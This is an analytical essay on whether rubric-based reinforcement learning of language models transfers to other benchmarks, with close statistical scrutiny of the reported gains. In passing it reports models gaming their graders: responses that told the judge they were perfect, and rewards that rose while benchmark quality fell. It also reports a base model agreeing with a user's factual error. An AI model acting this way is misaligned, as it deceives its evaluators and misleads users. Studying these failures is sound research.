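On these assumptions, training removed about 14% of the failures on individual criteria in AdvancedIF, compared with 37% (15.5 points out of 42.1) on the held-out ComplexConstraints prompts. Real failures cluster within responses, and in the extreme case where a response meets either every criterion or none, the AdvancedIF figure falls to 9%. Either way, the improvement was much smaller on single messages from another benchmark than on prompts from the training source. Some of the held-out gain probably depends on the mix of tasks and constraints in ComplexConstraints, although the failures left on AdvancedIF may also be harder to fix.

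System steerability improved about twice as much as performance on single messages. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that one skill, handling many constraints, explains all the gains. If it did, performance on single messages should have improved at least as much, because a long single message resembles the training data more closely than a system prompt does.

The MultiChallenge scores are noisier because each axis has few conversations. Counting each conversation as one trial per model gives a standard error on the change of about 8 points for instruction retention, 10 for self-coherence and 6 for inference memory. These figures probably overstate the noise, since both models answered the same conversations, four times each. Still, only instruction retention has a gain well beyond what the choice of conversations could plausibly explain. It also accounts for more than half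 of the overall improvement.

Surge AI attributes that improvement to early instructions no longer losing their influence as a conversation goes on. But Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible relation between the number of turns and the score when they tested six leading models. The conversations are also short, averaging about 1,200 words. If Qwen3-4B's scores also show no relation to the number of turns, distance from the first turn was probably not the main problem. Training may instead have changed which instruction the model follows when an old rule conflicts with the kind of answer the latest message seems to call for.

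### The axis missing from the results

Mehta and colleagues leave version editing out of their table. They say the three axes they show most directly test carrying instructions and context across turns, and that the overall score covers all four axes. The version editing scores can therefore be calculated from the others.

In the original MultiChallenge results, the average gives each axis equal weight, whatever its number of conversations. With that weighting, the version-editing scores are

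$$4 \times 41.1 - (23.6 + 33.5 + 59.5) = 47.8$$

before training and

$$4 \times 51.2 - (45.7 + 44.0 + 65.3) = 49.8$$

after it, a gain of 2 points.

Mehta and colleagues may have weighted the MultiChallenge axes differently, though. Their overall AdvancedIF scores of 28.2% and 36.6% match an average weighted by the number of prompts in each category. A plain average of the three categories would have given 28.5% and 37.0%. If they weighted MultiChallenge the same way, version editing rose from about 29.1% to 30.4%, a gain of 1.3 points.

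Results from other models slightly support the lower pair of scores. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, calls version editing the most difficult axis and reports an average score of about 38.5% on it. A base score of 47.8% would put an untrained 4-billion-parameter model well above that average. However, model size is a poor predictor of scores on this axis. In tests by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.6% and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12.2%.

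Each of the 41 conversations is worth 2.4 points, which is more than the gain under either weighting. Rounding in the published scores could change the gain by about a point. With so few conversations, a real improvement of several points could also have gone undetected.

In one of the version-editing conversations, a user changes a workshop schedule several times and then asks for the plan from before the end time changed. The model has to work out which version the user means, reproduce it accurately and apply the new edit. Some earlier instructions no longer hold. In the instruction-retention conversations, by contrast, the user states an explicit rule and says it always applies, and nothing later contradicts it.

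A general ability to track constraints should help with both fixed and changing rules. The large gain on fixed rules and the tiny gain on changing ones suggest that training taught a narrower skill, which is to keep obeying an explicit instruction whatever the latest message asks for. Mehta and colleagues mention iterative document editing among the situations behind their prompts, so unfamiliarity with editing doesn't obviously explain the weak result. But version editing also requires accurate copying, so a model could get better at knowing which instructions are in force and still fail because it copies the old text incorrectly.

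### A conversation before and after training

Surge AI's clearest example comes from the instruction-retention axis. A user first asks for replies of no more than three sentences. Eight turns later, the user asks for a complete step-by-step camera setup for photographing the Milky Way. The base model writes five sentences, with an introduction, three numbered steps and a closing line. The trained model gives the equipment, settings, composition and shutter technique in three sentences.

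This counts against the idea that training only made answers longer, because the trained model succeeded by writing less. But a three-sentence limit is the kind of formatting rule that Surge AI says a model can learn as a reflex. The example shows the model remembering a simple rule when it would be easy to break, but not working through requirements that depend on one another.

In another example, the model has told a game developer that the volcano Olympus Mons is on Mars. Much later, the developer refers to it as being on Venus. The base model goes along with the mistake, while the trained model corrects it and designs the weapon the developer asked for. This change is useful but may have little to do with constraints. The base model may well have been able to give the right location but agreed with the user instead. Training could have raised the score here by making the model more likely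 to correct users.

Surge AI chose examples in which the base model failed all four runs and the trained model passed all four. That rules out cases where the trained model got lucky once, but it also selects the largest improvements. A few conversations might flip like this by chance even if the models were equally good. If both models had a 50% chance of passing each run, each conversation would have a 1 in 256 chance of flipping this way, and MultiChallenge has 273 conversations. A count of these cases would be more informative alongside a count of the reverse, where the base model passed every run and the trained model failed every run.

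### Who wrote AdvancedIF

According to Meta's paper, Surge AI was the outside vendor for the AdvancedIF benchmark's prompts and rubrics. Human experts wrote all of them by hand, and whoever wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric. Meta specified the kinds of instruction to cover.

Meta therefore designed the benchmark, but Surge AI provided the writers. Mehta and colleagues call the benchmark independently authored. This is misleading, even if different people wrote the two sets of rubrics, because Surge AI also provided the writers for the training set.

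MultiChallenge is a useful check because it comes from Scale AI, a competitor of Surge AI. Language models drafted its conversations, and Scale AI's annotators edited them. The trained model gained 10.1 points on MultiChallenge and 8.4 on AdvancedIF. If Surge AI's house style explained most of the transfer, the gain should have been smaller on MultiChallenge. Shared authorship weakens AdvancedIF as independent evidence, but it can't be the main explanation for the results as a whole.

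### Meta's own training method

He and colleagues also trained a model with rubrics, using a method they call Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). They started with Llama 4 Maverick, which is much larger than Qwen3-4B. Surge AI's writers supplied the training prompts here too, but a language model wrote the rubrics. Meta had fine-tuned that model on thousands of rubrics written by human experts, also collected through Surge AI. Another fine-tuned model acted as judge.

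The average AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The gains followed nearly the same pattern as in Surge AI's run:

| Test | ComplexConstraints run | RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: single messages | +6.0 | +5.7 |
| AdvancedIF: carried context | +7.1 | +5.4 |
| AdvancedIF: system steerability | +12.4 | +9.1 |
| MultiChallenge overall | +10.1 | +2.9 |

The two runs used different base models, rubrics, judges and rewards, yet system steerability improved most in both. This makes it more likely that rubric training caused the improvement. RIFL's rubrics came from a model, which suggests that the effect doesn't require dense rubrics written by experts.

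Mehta and colleagues compare their gain of 8.4 points with RIFL's 6.7, and note that RIFL trained on data more like the test. They call the comparison suggestive, and it supports little more than that because the starting points were very different. RIFL eliminated about 14% of the failures on AdvancedIF and the ComplexConstraints run about 12%, so by that measure RIFL did slightly better. Surge AI's post also contrasts its 1,000 examples with the roughly 19,000 prompts behind RIFL's reward, but those prompts were used to train RIFL's judge, while Surge AI used a ready-made judge from OpenAI.

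RIFL's gains were smaller outside AdvancedIF. The 2.9-point improvement on MultiChallenge amounts to about eight conversations and could be partly chance. The score on IFEval, an older benchmark, rose from 89.9% to 90.0%. IFEval tests simple formatting rules that a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the model already did so well on it that the result is weak evidence about whether the skills transfer.

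He and colleagues also compared ways of turning the verdicts into a reward, and the result complicates the case for partial credit. In one of their examples, a request for hikes in the Ozarks had seven criteria. The response met six but missed one because its headings were bold but not also italic and underlined. Partial credit would give it 6/7, or about 0.86. RIFL's standard reward would give it zero because it required a response to meet every criterion.

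The all-or-nothing reward raised the AdvancedIF average to 58.1%, while partial credit raised it to 53.6%, about 2 points above the untrained model. An equal mix of the two also did worse than all-or-nothing. (The paper reports an average of 55.7% for the mix, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%.) He et al. suggest that the strict reward pushes the model to meet every requirement, which is also what the benchmark measures, and that partial credit may let more of the judge's errors into the reward.

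Surge AI may still have been right not to use an all-or-nothing reward. Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of the AdvancedIF tasks, so an all-or-nothing reward could still separate many of its rollouts on similar prompts. Qwen3-4B would seldom have passed a ComplexConstraints prompt outright, so it would have learned little from such a reward. Partial credit may be necessary for training a weak model on hard prompts, even if it isn't better in general.

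RIFL also needed additional criteria against responses that told the judge they were perfect, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Training on AdvancedIF itself

The *Autorubric* run used AdvancedIF's 402 single-message prompts and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a close relative of the model Surge AI trained. Rao and Callison-Burch trained it with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The judging cost about $12.

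On the 81 validation prompts, the mean share of criteria met rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The higher score comes from the best of ten versions of the model, all tested on those same prompts, and picking the best one this way tends to exaggerate the gain. With fresh responses and the second judge, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The chosen version's responses were also a third shorter than before, averaging 733 tokens instead of 1,097, so greater length can't explain the higher scores. Most of the improvement was on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. It seems to have learned mostly to present its answers as requested.

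Rao and Callison-Burch then tested the model on IFEval. Scores held steady or improved for eight of the nine types of instruction, and punctuation improved most, by 4.5 points. They had not used IFEval to choose the version of the model, so it is a cleaner test than the validation score. But the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). If training had made no difference, an imbalance at least that large between newly passed and newly failed prompts would appear about 28% of the time.

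The run was probably too small to be conclusive. It used about 320 training prompts with 2,400 criteria, while the ComplexConstraints run had roughly seven times as many criteria. IFEval also tests only rules of form, which are common in the AdvancedIF training prompts, so even a significant gain would have been better evidence that formatting habits transfer than that the model had learned to handle interdependent requirements.

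## From written answers to multiple choice and other subjects

Language models graded both outside tests in the ComplexConstraints run, so part of the gain could come from features such as a confident tone or tidy layout that raise the graders' scores. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because a program compares the letter the model chose with the correct one.

This kind of check is useful because rewards can rise while the quality of the work falls. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model write the rubrics for its own training, and deliberately ran more rounds than they recommend. From the second round to the fourth, the model's average reward rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while its average score on three outside research benchmarks fell from 51.3 to 22.7.

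GPQA is the most common multiple-choice test in this work. Experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote its questions to be hard for non-experts, even with internet access. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The main set has 448 questions, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 on which experts agreed about the answer.

A program scores GPQA, so a gain there can't come from pleasing a judge. Such a gain can count against the judge-pleasing explanation, but it gives little support to the claim about constraint tracking, because the only instruction is usually to choose one option. A model may improve because it recalls more chemistry, reasons for longer, or more reliably puts its answer where the scoring program reads it.

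### Training on science, medicine and research questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. One science prompt asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Its rubric requires the response to choose ethanol and explain the choice by the two liquids' polarity.

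They mainly compared their rubric-trained models with one they trained on a single overall rating from a judge without a rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond. Both figures are relative, so if the comparison model answered 35% of the GPQA questions correctly, for example, a 7% gain would be about 2.5 points, or five questions. The HealthBench gain is larger, but GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. A later section covers how rubric-trained medical answers fare with judges that don't see the rubric.

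In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered without access to the source document, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had access to the relevant passage. The average reward on held-out questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%.

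The researchers expected the training to transfer habits rather than facts. They suggested that criteria about precision, meeting constraints and justifying each step might help on other tests that reward the same behaviour. In their tests, the trained model did better than the original on GPQA and on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

Mei and colleagues used far fewer training prompts and put more work into the rubrics. For each prompt, a model searched for relevant facts and common mistakes, then turned its findings into yes-or-no criteria. The policy, Qwen3-8B, first studied 1,000 worked examples to learn how to use a search tool. It then trained on 1,000 prompts about research, science and medicine, plus some long-form writing. The researchers trained separate copies with rubrics from GPT-5, from Gemini, from the policy itself in one to three rounds, and from the datasets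 that supplied the prompts.

The researchers tested the copies on three research benchmarks and on GPQA, MMLU (which covers 57 subjects) and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Comparing the copies with the researchers' own model just before rubric training shows the effect of that training better than comparing them with other laboratories' models, which the researchers emphasise. Compared with that earlier model, the copy trained with Gemini's rubrics gained 6.5 points on GPQA, and the copy trained with GPT-5's rubrics gained 3.2 points on GPQA but lost 1.5 on MMLU.

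### Which gains exceed sampling error

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 35% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3.4 points. The difference between two such scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is about 4.8 points. The gain would have to exceed 9.4 points, or about 19 questions, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

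The table applies the same calculation to the published scores.

| Study | Test | Questions | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | 198 | +8.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GPQA Main | 448 | +8.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | MATH | 5,000 | +2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | GSM8K | 1,319 | +0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
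| Mei and colleagues, Gemini's rubrics | GPQA | 400 | +6.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Mei and colleagues, GPT-5's rubrics | GPQA | 400 | +3.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Mei and colleagues, third round of own rubrics | MMLU-Pro | 400 | +4.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Mei and colleagues, third round of own rubrics | MMLU | 400 | +3.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Only the gains on GPQA Main and MATH exceed two standard errors. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main, so the gains on the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

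As with the MultiChallenge scores, these figures probably overstate the error, because both models answered the same questions. That makes little difference for the Llama model, which scored 24.2% on Diamond before training, no better than guessing. Its correct answers rose from 48 to 64 after training, but that gain would be clearly more than chance only if the trained model missed no more than 25 of the original 48. If those 48 were lucky guesses, it would miss about 32 of them on average.

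All six copies that Mei and colleagues trained did better on GPQA than the model they started from. This is weaker evidence than six independent gains would be, because all six are measured against the same starting score of 50.8%. If that score was low by chance, all six gains are overstated. One copy scored 55.8% in the main results and 54.3% in a second evaluation with the same search tool, which gives some idea of how much a score can vary without further training.

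Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten runs, each with the answer options in a different order. This reduces the noise between runs but doesn't add questions to the test, so a gain of around five questions on GPQA Diamond could still depend on which questions the test contains.

### Knowledge, answer format and search

Gunjal and colleagues chose science prompts to match the test's subjects, and their training data may also have included the test's answer format. They instructed the model that wrote the rubrics to include a criterion such as "The final answer is (B)" where a response needs a clear conclusion, which suggests that some training prompts were multiple-choice questions.

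Rubrics can also improve a model's recall of facts. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts give ethanol as the better solvent for boric acid, and the other half give benzene. The ethanol rollouts will earn more reward, and GRPO will make that answer more common, even though the policy never receives the reference answer. The policy may then do better on a multiple-choice question about solubility without having become better at following instructions.

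Bhattarai and colleagues take the smaller gains in mathematics as a sign that the model learned general problem-solving, which helps most on tests that resemble technical assessment. But better recall of science would also produce the largest gains in science. They also trained another copy of the model to imitate written answers based on the same documents. It earned 41.8% of the available reward on held-out questions, but they didn't test it on GPQA. If it had gained eight points there too, the documents would be a more likely cause than the rubrics.

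A base score at chance may also reflect a problem with answer format. A model that knows enough to score 33% will score about 25% if the scoring program can't read a quarter of its answers. If training fixed this, the higher score would look like a gain in scientific reasoning. Results from Mei and colleagues suggest that a test's set-up can matter this much. In their evaluation, Qwen3-8B scored only 40.0% on GPQA, well below the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 52.3%. The worked examples of tool use raised it to 50.8%, a bigger improvement than rubric training added to any copy afterwards. The examples came from a larger model, so they may have taught better reasoning as well as the format.

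In that study, the models could also search for information during the multiple-choice tests, so some of the gain might come from better searches. The main results used a prepared collection of relevant documents. When the researchers switched the model from the third round of self-written rubrics to live web search, its score fell from 78.0% to 73.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 85.0% to 81.3% on MMLU, while its GPQA score stayed the same. With the prepared documents, the model before rubric training had scored 73.8% on MMLU-Pro and 81.8% on MMLU. Without a live-search score for that earlier model, it's unclear whether the rubric-trained model would still do better on these two tests when both use live search.

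### What a rubric adds to a single score

None of these explanations depends much on whether the reward comes from a rubric. A model might learn the same chemistry, or the same habit of reasoning for longer, from any reasonably accurate reward. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison arms are therefore better evidence about rubrics than the before-and-after gains are.

In one set of runs they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The judge always gave each response one overall rating from 1 to 10, but it had different information to go on:

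| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the best rubric scored 12 points higher than training with a judge given neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning that information into a rubric added the other 4.2, so most of the improvement came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, which is some evidence against the idea that rubrics need expert authors. The training and test prompts came from the same source, so these figures measure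 learning within one benchmark. The equivalent comparison on GPQA Diamond showed only a small advantage for rubrics over reference answers.

Bhattarai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer separate marks for each criterion over one overall rating. Suppose the judge's error on each criterion is random, with variance τ², and unrelated to its errors on the others. With weights *w*, the variance of the error in the total reward is then

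$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Twenty equally weighted criteria reduce the variance to a twentieth. Unequal weights reduce it less. A rubric with one criterion from each of the four categories that Gunjal and colleagues use is equivalent to about 3.5 equally weighted criteria. But a shared error, such as a bias toward confident answers, affects every criterion in the same direction, so it doesn't average out.

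Across medicine and science, a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating produced the strongest results, ahead of a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each criterion. Surge AI's argument for transfer relies partly on marking each criterion separately, but here the rubric's content seems to have mattered more. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

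Adding criteria didn't reliably improve transfer. Mei and colleagues trained four copies of a model with self-written rubrics of different sizes. With 5 to 8 criteria, the average score on the multiple-choice tests was 72.8, compared with 68.8 before rubric training. With 40 to 50 criteria, it was 69.0, almost no gain. The pattern reversed on the research benchmarks, where small rubrics left the average nearly unchanged at 48.7 and the largest raised it to 50.6.

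Long rubrics may teach a model to cover more points, which would help on tests that reward coverage but do little for questions with one right answer. However, the pattern isn't smooth, as rubrics with 15 to 25 criteria gave the worst average on both kinds of test, and each rubric size had only one run.

### From everyday requests to law and moral reasoning

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change of subject in *QUBRIC*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and tested it on law, moral dilemmas and stories.

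Many everyday requests are too vague for a precise rubric. One user, for example, asked how to use machine learning for trading. Zhang and colleagues had several strong models answer, extracted the main points and built a narrower question around one of them. In the new version, a trader's model is 95% accurate on past data but loses money in live trading. The rubric requires the response to identify the flaw, which is that information from the future leaked into the training data.

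Asking a model to make the requests more specific worked badly. The model turned a general question about testosterone into one about the exact figure in a 2018 guideline that the policy couldn't access. Four sampled responses failed all six criteria, which gives GRPO no learning signal. Zhang and colleagues also wrote rubrics by comparing the policy's responses with those of stronger models, and kept only prompts on which the policy passed between 20% and 50% of the criteria.

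Their study includes comparisons that the ComplexConstraints run lacks. One copy of the model trained on requests from the same collection, with added formatting rules that a program could check. Another trained on the original requests with rubrics.

| Training | MoReBench (moral dilemmas) | PLawBench (Chinese legal work) | MuSR (reasoning about stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
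| Formatting rules | 52.3 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Rubrics, original requests | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Rubrics, rewritten requests | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the moral and legal tests, while a program checked the answers on MuSR. With the original requests, rubric training raised the moral and legal scores by more than two points each, but the MuSR score by only 0.2. This could happen if the training taught habits that the judge scores highly, but gains this small from single runs could also be noise.

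The rewritten requests led to gains on all three tests. MuSR is multiple choice, so its 4.3-point gain can't come from writing answers that suit a judge's preferences. With 756 questions, that gain is about 1.8 standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

The legal gain was 8.9 points when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the test and 4.2 points when the stricter Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Zhang and colleagues also tried Sonnet 4.6 as the judge during training. With Sonnet 4.6 grading the legal test, the copy trained this way scored 41.3, no higher than copies trained with two Qwen judges (41.3 and 42.8). This is evidence against habits fitted to one particular judge, but not against habits that score well with all of them. A second policy, GLM-4.5-Air, gained 6.9 points on the legal test after training on the same data.

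The gain also varied with the kind of legal work. The model improved by 12.6 points at drafting documents, 10.7 at advising members of the public and 3.2 at analysing cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that case analysis depends heavily on knowledge of the statutes, which a model doesn't learn from everyday requests. This fits the prediction that a general skill helps only in subjects the model has already learned. However, drafting and advice leave the most room for longer and more thorough answers, and the model's responses grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters during training.

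The legal documents are the closest these four studies come to testing a different kind of finished work, but they are still prose. None of the studies tests whether a model can produce spreadsheets or slides, which require correct formulas, cell references or layout.

The training that improved reasoning in new subjects did not make the model better at following simple formatting rules. Training on those rules raised the score on IFEval, which tests them, from 84.0 to 89.4, but barely changed the average score across law, morals and stories. Rubric training on the rewritten requests raised that average by 6.3 points but lowered the IFEval score to 82.3. It brought modest gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, whose instructions are less mechanical. However, the rewriting also changed what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of the training data, criteria about chains of reasoning rose from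 6% to 25% of the total, so the model may have improved at law and stories because it practised reasoning about situations, not because it learned to keep track of more constraints.

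## From one simulated workplace to other tool-use tasks

In tool-use tests, models take actions, such as refunding an order or entering a grade, rather than writing text or choosing between answers as in the tests in the previous sections. A program can often check whether the model carried out these actions. Tool-use tests also test the claim about workflow decomposition most directly, because the model has to find information, act on it and keep track of what it has already done.

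### The CoreCraft run

CoreCraft, the simulated computer-parts shop, has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties and company policies. The model works with them through 23 tools, which let it search orders, process returns or check whether computer parts are compatible. As in a real company's database, some timestamps conflict and some records are incomplete.

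Each rollout has its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one doesn't affect the others. The model calls tools until it writes a final response, which GPT-5-mini grades against the rubric. One criterion requires the response to point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, for a single pass through the 1,000 training tasks. Its pass rate on the 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. That gain of 11.4 points is a little over twice its standard error of about 5.3 points.

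The clearest example of a changed workflow is a task in which a computer case doesn't fit the motherboard. Before training, the model checked only some of the parts against each other and made its recommendations in the wrong order. After training, it dealt with the mismatch first and the price last.

The order matters because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If the model computes the total before replacing the case, the total is wrong, and if it makes a recommendation before finishing the checks, it may include a part that doesn't fit.

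### How far each test is from the shop

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on three outside benchmarks. The table lists the held-out tasks first, then the outside benchmarks roughly by how much they differ from CoreCraft.

| Test | What the model does | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out | Handles support tasks at the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% | +11.4 |
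| τ²-Bench Retail | Serves a simulated customer of another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| BFCL Simple | Makes one function call | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |
| BFCL Parallel | Makes several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| Toolathlon | Completes long jobs across many applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |

**τ²-Bench** tests customer service conversations in which a language model plays the customer. In the Retail domain, the model being tested has to look up orders, apply the shop's policies and reply. The shop and its tools are new, but the job is nearly the same as in CoreCraft, so habits suited to retail support could produce much of the gain. The gain is also uncertain, because even if Retail had 165 tasks, the size of the benchmark's whole predecessor, its standard error for a single run would be 4.9 points.

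The benchmark has other domains, including airlines and telecoms. *ToolVerse* (2026), a study of training in many tool environments, reports results for these as well as Retail. Mehta and colleagues report only Retail, both in the CoreCraft paper and in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. The other domains would have been a better test of transfer because they involve the same form of work in a different business.

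*Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use*, from Toloka, another company that sells training data, shows why the missing domains matter. A model trained on enterprise tasks gained 6 to 11 points on the airline and retail parts of τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark. It lost ground on telecoms because the training scenarios had taught it to try to use tools that belong to the customer in that test. The overall gain was 2.8 points. If Toloka had published only the retail result, readers would have seen a much larger improvement and missed an example of an environment-specific heuristic.

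**BFCL**, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The subjects vary widely, but the model practised this skill in every CoreCraft rollout. Training halved the failures on BFCL Parallel, where a request such as the weather in Paris and Rome needs two calls that can run in parallel. If that test has 200 questions, as its half-point scores suggest, the gain is nine questions, or about 1.8 standard errors.

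These parts of BFCL involve little planning, because the request usually makes clear which calls the model needs. BFCL also has multi-turn sections, some of which leave out a necessary function or parameter. Results on the multi-turn sections would be more informative about workflows, but Mehta and colleagues don't report them.

**Toolathlon** is much less like the shop. Its 108 tasks span 32 applications and 604 tools (Li, Zhao and colleagues, *The Tool Decathlon*, 2025). In one task, the model collects homework from email, runs each student's Python file and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in the course management system Canvas. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest file counts. Other tasks involve Kubernetes, which manages software running across many computers.

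Many of the requests leave requirements unstated. One asks the model to add job applicants to a database without giving the format, so the model has to copy the format of the existing entries. The tasks are also long. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 26.8 rounds of tool calls, compared with 3.8 in the multi-turn part of BFCL.

Toolathlon uses a separate script for each task to check the final state of the software, such as the grades in Canvas. CoreCraft training rewarded only the written response, and Toolathlon's scripts don't grade writing style. The gain on Toolathlon therefore can't come from writing answers that judges score highly, and knowledge of computer parts would rarely help.

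Toolathlon still overlaps with CoreCraft. Both connect the model to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface, and 11 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks involve online shops. General practice with MCP tools could help on Toolathlon even if the model learned nothing new about planning.

Training removed about 15% of the failures on held-out CoreCraft tasks and 8% on Toolathlon. The smaller gain on Toolathlon is consistent with the model having both improved generally and learned habits suited to CoreCraft, though the remaining Toolathlon failures may also be harder to fix.

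### More tasks solved, or the same tasks solved more often

Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model on Toolathlon three times. They report the average pass rate, the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved in all three runs. Readers can use these figures to calculate how many tasks each version solved zero, one, two or three times.

| Successful runs out of three | Tasks before training | Tasks after training |
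|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the change is in consistency. The number of tasks solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, while the number solved every time rose from 10 (9.3%) to 19 (17.6%). Consistency matters to a company that wants to rely on an agent.

It also gives some support to elicitation. Across three runs, the untrained model solved 32 different tasks, more than the 28 or so that the trained model solved in a typical run. Much of the gain from training may therefore be a higher success rate on tasks the model could already sometimes do. The six extra tasks could mean that it also learned something new, but three attempts are too few to establish which tasks the untrained model could never solve.

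Based on the table, random variation in the runs gives the 6.8-point gain a standard error of about 2 points, so the trained model is very probably better on these 108 tasks. It is less certain that the gain would recur on other tasks of the same kind. For that question, the standard error is 4.9 points if the two versions' results are treated as independent, which makes the gain 1.4 standard errors. This overstates the noise because both versions attempted the same tasks, but a better estimate would require each task's results.

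Both estimates assume that the two versions ran under the same conditions. Mehta and colleagues say that they tested the trained model through Toolathlon's private evaluation service, but they don't describe how they obtained the base model's scores. If those came from a separate evaluation, differences in the set-up could account for some of the gap. (The CoreCraft paper also gives the gain as 6.2 points in one place and 6.8 in another. The lower figure matches the trained model's score in two of the three runs, and the higher one uses the average of all three.)

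### Extra turns and missing baselines

The trained model had 36% more successes on Toolathlon and took 19% more turns per task, so turns per solved task fell from about 148 to 130. The improvement therefore reflects more successes per turn as well as more turns.

Thoroughness could still explain much of the gain, because success doesn't have to grow in proportion to effort. A model that always stops one step before saving its file fails every time, but would succeed with one more turn. The average also combines solved and unsolved tasks. If most of the extra turns went into tasks that the model still failed, they explain little of the improvement.

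Across different models, more turns don't reliably mean better results. On the March 2026 leaderboard for *The Tool Decathlon*, GLM-5, the successor to GLM 4.6, solved 39.2% of tasks with an average of 16.5 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking solved 35.2% with an average of 43.7. A more direct test, which Mehta and colleagues don't report, would be to tell the untrained GLM 4.6 to check its work and allow it the extra turns.

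They also argue that the gains were broadest in the kinds of Toolathlon task structured like CoreCraft's, such as retrieving data in several steps and satisfying constraints. If true, this would be good evidence that the model learned workflows rather than facts about a shop. But their breakdown by category gives scores only for the trained model, which solved 37.8% of tasks in data analysis and finance and 8.3% of those in Notion, a note-taking application. Without the base model's scores, we can't tell where training helped, because the finance tasks may have been easier from the start.

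The categories are also small. The Notion score comes from one success in 12 attempts at four tasks, too few to show a weakness. Online shopping, the category closest to CoreCraft in subject, came third at 30.3%, but that score isn't evidence for or against transfer either.

A category's score after training can be a poor measure of how much the model improved. Surge AI did publish baselines by category for another run on Toolathlon. In that run, the trained model scored lowest on office tasks, at 16.5%, but it had improved most on them, because the base model had solved none. It scored highest on shopping, at 61.5%, but the base model had already reached 50.0%.

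The CoreCraft results therefore make some transfer likely, but they don't identify its cause. Mehta and colleagues propose comparing the environment with weaker versions that use synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer kinds of record. Until someone runs those comparisons, it remains plausible that training on a thousand long tool-use tasks with a much cruder grader would produce a similar gain.

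### Office tasks with programs as graders

The office-task run behind Surge AI's figures on partial credit also provides evidence about transfer, without using a language model as judge. Surge AI's post on ComplexConstraints calls this run General Agent Tasks and presents it as the same recipe in another domain. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

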